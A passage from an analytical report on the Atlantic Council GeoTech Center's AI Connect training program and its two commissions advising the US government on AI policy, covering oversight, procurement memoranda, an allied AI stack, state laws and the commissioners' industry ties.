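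On the national security panel, Paul Myler of Australia described the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as fundamentally about sharing data. He thought AI could improve joint work with Japan and India on tracking activity at sea, and he wanted partners to collaborate on health and climate as well. He also pointed to the vast amounts of data China collects. David Nelson of Canada found the early uses of AI helpful but difficult, and noted that the Five Eyes countries differ in their capacity for AI and their comfort with it. Some members would therefore benefit from shared data sooner than others.

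Avery Alpha of the US Department of Homeland Security was the most cautious of the three. She wanted human oversight of AI output and warned against fully embracing AI before understanding its risks. Yet she also described using AI to screen for people from adversary nations who exploit the immigration system. Oversight helps there only if the officer has enough evidence to reject the software's result. The person flagged is in a weaker position than the officer because the reasons may be classified, which fits poorly with the OECD's transparency principle.

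Francesca Palmiotto, a law professor at IE University in Spain, raised a similar problem at an AI Connect webinar on the courts that November. According to the Atlantic Council, she warned against software that supposedly judges from asylum seekers' emotions whether they are telling the truth.

On a third panel, about governments' own use of AI, Sunayna Tuteja of the Federal Reserve argued that agencies can adapt existing procedures to generative AI. She also described efforts to train government staff to use the tools well, according to AWS's *U.S. Government officials, allies, and private sector leaders discuss responsible AI innovation*. Her approach resembles Bray's preference for updating existing laws. It works best where an agency already has good procedures, and many of the governments in AI Connect were still writing theirs.

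### What the program achieved

No evaluation or final report on either cohort appears to be public. The available evidence is limited to attendance figures, event summaries and participants' comments.

The most promising figure comes from the Bahrain This Week columnist, who wrote that 70 percent of the first cohort were working on national AI strategies or regulations. This suggests the center recruited the right people, but it does not show whether they wrote better rules afterwards.

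Participants' comments are positive but mostly about contacts and opportunities. Jibu Elias, who led a Mozilla program on responsible computing in India, said he had gained a global view of AI issues and a chance to present what was happening in India. Nashilongo Gervasius, a lecturer in Namibia, used AI Connect's travel money to attend AI conferences in Geneva and San Francisco, where she met international and US officials. This is direct evidence for the program's second aim, because she joined discussions she might otherwise have missed. Neither participant linked the program to a particular law or policy.

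The State Department has ways to measure more than attendance. Under its 2024 call for applications for a related program, *Building Capacity for Responsible, Inclusive, and Rights-Respecting Approaches to AI*, the organization running the program was to count both the people who showed improved knowledge and the strategies and laws that governments drafted or improved with American help. The same funding partnership supported AI Connect, so the center may have reported similar numbers privately.

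Such numbers would not be enough to prove that the training had an effect. If most participants were already drafting a strategy when they joined, they might have published it within a year anyway. An African ministry could also have taken the same ideas from UNESCO or the African Union's 2024 AI strategy. A better test would compare drafts from before and after the training, or participants' work with that of applicants the center turned down.

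### After the second cohort

AI Connect seems to have ended with its second cohort, possibly before that cohort finished the program. The center's list of events stops at the eighth webinar, on November 6, 2024, and includes only one workshop for the cohort. The Bahraini columnist expected a closing symposium in Washington in March 2025, but it is not on the list. There is no sign of a third cohort, and the Stimson Center now describes the program in the past tense.

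In January 2025 the new US administration froze most foreign aid. AI Connect relied on such aid, so the freeze may have cut it short, but neither the State Department nor the center appears to have given a reason.

The Meridian International Center, a Washington nonprofit, won the award for a related but separate 2024 program, with the Atlantic Council as a partner. According to Meridian's program page, the plan was to train officials and civil society groups over 36 months, partly through UN meetings.

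### Whose rules did it teach?

A government that pays to train foreign officials can use the training to promote its own rules. Potomac Officers Club's *Atlantic Council to Continue Work Under State Department's AI Connect II* gives the official title of the second cohort's project as "Promoting American Leadership, Democratic Values, and Economic Prosperity in Artificial Intelligence." The State Department funded the project through a cooperative agreement, which gives officials a larger part in running a project than a grant does. One of the funding partnership's four goals was to expand markets for American technology.

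The best reply is that the program taught principles dozens of governments had agreed on. OECD and Japanese officials explained them alongside Americans, participants heard about UNESCO's alternative, and Orero used the program's own platform to criticize systems from richer countries.

This is a good defense of the text, but it has two limits. Apart from the OECD's own members and the European Union, only eight countries had endorsed the principles by May 2024, so most of the governments the program was meant to help had probably not endorsed them. The principles also leave most practical choices open, so a country can agree with them without agreeing with the American way of applying them, and American documents were the first examples participants heard in the April 2024 webinar. That doesn't make the examples bad, and other countries can adapt the NIST framework freely.

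The department was more explicit in its other programs. In its 2024 call, it sought workshops on UNESCO's recommendation "in ways consistent with U.S. policy preferences," using a fund for countering Chinese influence. The U.S. Department of State's *Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption (FAIIA)*, a 2026 call from the bureau that funded AI Connect, offers $4 million for a program to oppose "excessive and onerous regulation" abroad. The bureau hopes partner countries will eventually buy American AI. It still wants to train officials and support privacy protections, but it will also track the number and value of the resulting business deals and how many involve a US company.

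The objection applies much more strongly to FAIIA than to AI Connect. AI Connect's participants could judge American advice against the OECD principles, a text from outside the US government. The goals and activities in the FAIIA call do not mention those principles.

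## Two commissions' advice to the US government

The GeoTech Center has also advised the US government through two commissions. The 2021 Commission covered AI among many other subjects, including satellites, supply chains and vaccines. The AI Commission, which worked from October 2025 to June 2026, dealt only with AI and treated it largely as a contest with China.

### The 2021 Commission on trust, data and health

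The Atlantic Council's *Report of the Commission on the Geopolitical Impacts of New Technologies* (2021) sets goals for the United States and its allies up to 2031. The commission called the previous ten years a decade of decreasing trust in government and big technology companies. Most of its advice relevant to AI concerns the data and infrastructure that AI systems depend on:

- Privacy: develop a US data privacy standard.
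- Auditing: give an organization the power to audit trust in the digital economy.
- Standards: assess existing standards for trustworthy digital infrastructure.
- Public education: teach people to recognize trustworthy digital information.
- Security: continuously monitor the software and hardware that federal agencies use, and make security testing widely available to companies and government.
- Health: build a global early warning system for pandemics.

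In its summary, the commission assigned most of this work to "the US government" as a whole. It was more specific about cybersecurity, where it asked the administration to update its plan for carrying out the National Cyber Strategy.

Several of these recommendations depend on each other. The auditing body would have little to audit until the government had settled what companies may do with personal data. The health proposal also depends on such rules, because countries and patients will hesitate to share health data if they do not know who can use it. The commission was interested in sentinel surveillance, in which selected sites collect detailed data on a disease so that officials notice an outbreak earlier than they would from routine reports. It expected genomics to help detect both natural and weaponized pathogens, and AI and sensors to help people notice changes around them.

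The advice on privacy and cybersecurity seems to have had limited effect. Five years later, the AI Commission urged the government in its report to avoid "repeating challenges seen in privacy regulation." It also said that federal cybersecurity bodies had been weakened and that one of them, a review board that had investigated major incidents, had been dissolved.

### Public trust and competitiveness

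The AI Commission published its findings on June 1, 2026, in the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI*. They cover six domains: innovation, talent, governance, supply chains, energy, and allies and partners. The commission's main conclusion is that these domains depend on each other and the government should manage them together. For example, new data centers are of little use if the grid cannot power them.

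The commission's first general finding is that competitiveness requires public trust. It cites a poll in which 38 percent of Americans were excited about AI, compared with 79 to 84 percent of people in China, Indonesia and Thailand, and a 2025 poll in which 60 percent of Americans somewhat or fully distrusted AI. The second poll is better evidence for the finding, since people can trust a technology without being excited about it.

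The commission argues that people who distrust AI will use it less and oppose public projects that support it, which will slow the country down. There is some evidence for the claim about opposition. In an Atlantic Council column, Frederick Kempe, the Council's president and a member of the commission, described thousands of people in Salt Lake City protesting against a planned 40,000-acre data center. The claim about use is weaker. The commission itself cites a survey in which more than half of Americans aged 14 to 29 used AI daily or weekly, even as they became angrier about it. American companies also still make the most capable models, despite the distrust. The commission's claim that the country "cannot compete effectively" without trust is therefore too strong, though its milder statement that distrust might slow progress is easier to defend.

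The commission wants policymakers and companies to show people that AI benefits them and to provide clear protections. Polls suggest these protections matter a great deal. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, reported that 80 percent of US adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules.

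But Americans also doubt the government that would enforce those rules. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field, only 31 percent trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. That was the lowest share in any country surveyed, and the average was 54 percent. Official assurances may therefore persuade few people, which is a good reason for the independent checks on AI systems that the commission recommends in its chapter on innovation.

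### Health care

The AI Commission is more concerned with getting hospitals and other health providers to use AI than with the ethics of health technology, the subject of Felt's 2024 guide. It suggests tax credits, low-interest loans, existing grant programs, and federally funded pilots that would test AI in demanding settings and produce guidance for others. Kempe says that medical breakthroughs for chronic illness, for example, could win public trust.

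The pilots are the best part of this advice. A pilot of the emergency department tool described earlier could measure how many emergencies it misses in each age group before other hospitals buy it. The grants are riskier because the commission would allow them to require the adoption of AI. A hospital that would lose its grant by switching the tool off has a financial reason to keep it, even if the hospital's own tests show that the tool is failing patients over 80.

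### Rules for the government's own AI

Federal agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI by April 2026, according to Felt and Pan (2026) in *Governance of AI*, the report's governance chapter. About one in eight of these (445) were high-impact, which broadly means that the system's output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, tells agencies how to handle AI through memoranda. Felt and Pan discuss three from 2025:

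- M-25-21 (April) covers the use of AI. It tells agencies to remove barriers to adoption, appoint chief AI officers and manage the risks of high-impact systems.
- M-25-22 (April) covers buying AI and aims to make purchases simpler.
- M-26-04 (December) covers generative AI, especially large language models. It adds requirements on transparency, documentation and unbiased outputs.

If the hospital belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs, the first memorandum would require it to manage the risks of its emergency department tool, and the second would affect how it bought the tool. The third would matter if the tool used a language model to read patients' notes.

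The memoranda bind agencies, not companies or states, and a new administration can replace them. M-25-21 replaced a memorandum from 2024. Felt and Pan also found that agencies apply the guidance unevenly, and that no statute sets consistent standards or defines which uses are allowed.

They therefore propose a federal framework with five parts:

1. Risk tiers, with stricter rules for systems that could do more harm.
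2. Procurement standards, which set what agencies must require from vendors.
3. Data governance, which covers how organizations handle and share data.
4. Transparency requirements.
5. Incident reporting, so that the government learns of failures.

These headings are sensible, but the proposal leaves the hard decisions under each one open. Felt and Pan want a mix of mandatory and voluntary standards, but they don't say which parts should be mandatory, what puts a system in a higher tier, or who must report an incident and how quickly. The hospital could not tell from the proposal whether it would have to report a missed emergency.

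Their advice on procurement is more practical. Agencies should write contracts around outcomes, audit their data before they buy, and work with evaluation experts at NIST to standardize their assessments. The veterans' hospital, for example, could pay based on how many emergencies the tool catches rather than on its features. But the hospital would need someone who understands the results, and the government has struggled to keep such people. Many of the 200 AI experts it recruited in 2024 left during the 2025 staff cuts. A new program, Tech Force, aims to recruit about 1,000 technical experts for limited terms.

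### Defense

Felt and Pan want federal AI strategy to favor uses that strengthen defense readiness. They recommend joint investment with allies in AI infrastructure, coordinated export controls, and shared testing of AI systems relevant to defense. They also want policy to reflect that the same system can have civilian and military uses.

They cite Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department over military use of its Claude models as an example of how a company's safety policies can conflict with what the military wants, but they do not say who should decide in such a case. Their defense recommendations also leave out human oversight, which Avery Alpha of the Department of Homeland Security had called for at the center's 2024 conference.

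The report's last chapter comes closer to this problem. It raises the question of whether mutual defense commitments need to change if automated systems make life-and-death decisions faster than allied governments can consult each other, but leaves the answer to future work. The Defense Department launched a strategy in January 2026 to speed up its use of advanced AI, so it may settle the question in practice before that work is done.

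### The allied AI stack

An AI stack is everything an AI system needs to run, from chips and data centers to models and standards. The Trump administration wants to export an American one. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026) argues for an allied stack, which the United States and its partners would supply together.

One reason they give is that allies fear Washington could cut off their AI systems with a "kill switch" to force a diplomatic agreement, so many now want technology they control themselves. The other is that the United States needs help in areas such as chip manufacturing, high-bandwidth memory, open-source models and critical minerals.

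The proposal has several parts:

- an export framework that includes products from allied countries
- safety and security standards that the partners write together, with technical controls to verify them
- AI attachés at important US diplomatic missions
- a role for allied experts in the Tech Prosperity Corps, a US program to help developing countries use AI in public services
- shared institutions such as research consortia and standards bodies

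This would give allies more say and more business than the State Department's 2026 call for projects promoting American AI. It would not remove the kill switch, because Washington could still stop a service if an ally supplied the memory chips and an American company ran the model. Scott and Pan also recommend contingency plans and better assurances that services will continue, which address the fear more directly than a wider choice of suppliers. The problem became more pressing within weeks. In July, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* (2026) warned that until Congress acts, American developers' flagship products can be suspended at short notice. Foreign customers would presumably get little notice either.

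### Shared safety testing and the OECD

Scott and Pan also want the United States and the United Kingdom to share the results of their AI evaluations with other countries. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has carried out more than 40 evaluations of advanced models. An international network of such institutes already exists, now led by the United Kingdom instead of the United States. Scott and Pan propose expanding the network's membership, using the Five Eyes intelligence partnership as another channel, and building a system for sharing information on risks in real time.

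Many governments cannot test advanced models themselves, so they would benefit a great deal from shared results. But an evaluation that finds a way to misuse a model could also help an attacker, and wider sharing makes leaks more likely. The proposal includes encryption and access controls but doesn't set a rule for which results each country should see. Sharing cannot make up for weak tests either. By September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) was warning that the most advanced AI had exposed the limits of current testing.

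Scott and Pan write that many countries continue to work with bodies like the OECD "despite the recent pullback from the current US administration." They see an opportunity for American companies, which have long relationships with foreign governments and can compete by showing that they govern their AI well.

Neither Scott and Pan nor Felt and Pan mention the OECD AI Principles, a large change from AI Connect, which the center built around them. Scott and Pan want the United States to be more active in international organizations, but for AI standards they turn to the International Organization for Standardization. Companies can take part in its technical work, but they cannot replace governments in adopting and revising the OECD principles.

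### A national AI scorecard

The commission also proposes a national AI scorecard, a set of indicators that would track all six domains and public trust. It finds three faults in current measurement:

- People pay too much attention to benchmark scores and too little to how AI performs in real use.
- The relevant data are scattered across agencies, surveys and universities, with different definitions and time periods.
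- Policymakers have no clear way to separate early warnings from later results.

The third fault concerns leading indicators, which change before a problem becomes serious, and lagging indicators, such as productivity growth, which change only after the effects have begun. The commission's examples of leading indicators include too little teacher training and longer waits to connect new power plants to the grid.

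The commission counts public backlash as a lagging indicator, but it can also be a leading one. The protests in Utah came after people had lost trust in AI. They could also delay a data center, which makes them an early warning about computing power. The scorecard would have to list what each indicator is supposed to predict.

The trust indicators are meant to cover confidence in AI systems and in the institutions that use them. The commission also wants measures of whether systems are reliable, accurate and safe. The two kinds of measure should be kept separate. If patients' confidence in the hospital's tool rose from 50 to 70 percent in a survey, while the share of emergencies it misses rose from 2 to 3 percent, an average of the two results could show progress even though patients were in more danger.

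The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, has a framework for assessing AI competitiveness. Analysts using it first choose the outcomes they care about, such as influence over global technology standards, and then look for indicators. The commission starts with a broad set of indicators across its domains. That gives a fuller picture, but choosing outcomes first makes it easier to decide which indicators matter when they conflict.

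### Which recommendations could anyone check?

The commission calls its recommendations "directional rather than prescriptive." It wants them to last through changes of government, and a general direction leaves each administration free to choose its methods. Even so, some of the recommendations are specific enough to check:

| Recommendation | Who would act | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
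| Double nondefense AI research funding every year until it reaches $32 billion | Congress | Annual budgets |
| Assess AI's effects on jobs every quarter | Department of Labor | Four published reports a year |
| Train and certify officials who buy AI | OMB and the Federal Acquisition Institute | Number of officials certified |
| Pay for AI degrees in return for two years of government work | National Science Foundation | Number of graduates in federal jobs |
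| Permanently renew the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information | Congress | A new law |

The commission also reports that federal funding for AI research has stayed at about $3.3 billion a year. Doubling it annually from that level would bring it past $32 billion in the fourth year. A task force recommended $2.6 billion over six years, or more than $430 million a year, for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing and data. The program receives about $30 million a year.

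Other recommendations, such as "develop governance approaches that balance innovation, security, and strategic influence," are too vague for anyone to check whether the government has followed them. None of the six recommendations in the governance chapter has a deadline, a budget or a numerical target. The commission is more precise when it asks the government to spend money or train people than when it discusses rules for AI.

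### State laws and bills in Congress

State laws already settle some of the questions the commission left open. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require advanced-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires published frameworks but allows 15 days for incident reports. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

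These laws are narrower than the commission's proposal because they apply to large developers of advanced models. They probably wouldn't cover a small company that sells the emergency department tool. A federal framework that assigned risk tiers by what a system does, rather than who built it, could cover the tool. Felt and Pan's concern with "high-risk applications" suggests they would prefer this approach.

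By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of them yet law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for some harms to third parties. Felt and Pan propose no regulator, no power to block a model and no liability rule.

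The bills are also clearer about state law. Felt and Pan want less reliance on differing state rules, but they warn that a badly designed federal law could override state protections for civil rights and public safety. All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place, so companies would still face different rules in different states.

The White House has meanwhile relied more on industry. In October 2026 it launched a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Vinh Nguyen, writing about the task force in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, thinks self-regulation can be effective if the government and others take part. In the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026), Ray calls for binding enforcement or federal oversight. Her position is firmer than both Nguyen's and the governance chapter's, even though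 she wrote the chapter on talent in the same report.

### Who sat on the commission

Thirteen of the 19 commissioners worked for technology companies, including Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Kempe put the companies' combined value at nearly $18 trillion, about a quarter of the US stock market. Three commissioners came from the Atlantic Council, and the others were a lawyer, a consultant and the head of the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit. None was listed with a university post, though Kempe described the members as leaders from government, academia and industry.

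Six commissioners had jobs in government affairs, external affairs or public policy, according to the Atlantic Council's launch announcement (2025). People in such jobs usually represent their employer's interests to governments. One of the two co-chairs, Ron Ash, runs Accenture Federal Services, which sells technology services to federal agencies.

The Council's main protection against outside influence is its intellectual independence policy, which requires donors to agree that the Council controls the content and conclusions of its work. Council staff and contributors also wrote the chapters. But the policy covers only donors, and a commissioner can influence a report without donating. The findings reflect the commission's "collective deliberations," so companies took part in the discussions behind advice on how the government should regulate them and buy from them. The report also says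 nobody should attribute its findings to an individual commissioner or institution, which makes it hard to know what any company supported.

The recommendations give mixed evidence. Many would help the companies, including research funding, tax credits for adopting AI, faster federal purchasing and easier visas for skilled workers. Others would cost them money or sales. The commission wants data centers to pay the full cost of infrastructure built only for them. It also warns that selling advanced chips to adversaries could raise prices for American AI companies, which conflicts with Nvidia's interest in selling its chips.

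The vagueness of the governance chapter is harder to interpret. Companies that expect to face regulation have reason to prefer a framework without deadlines or penalties, but a large group seeking consensus might produce the same text without pressure from them. Publishing the commissioners' comments on the drafts would help readers judge which explanation is right.
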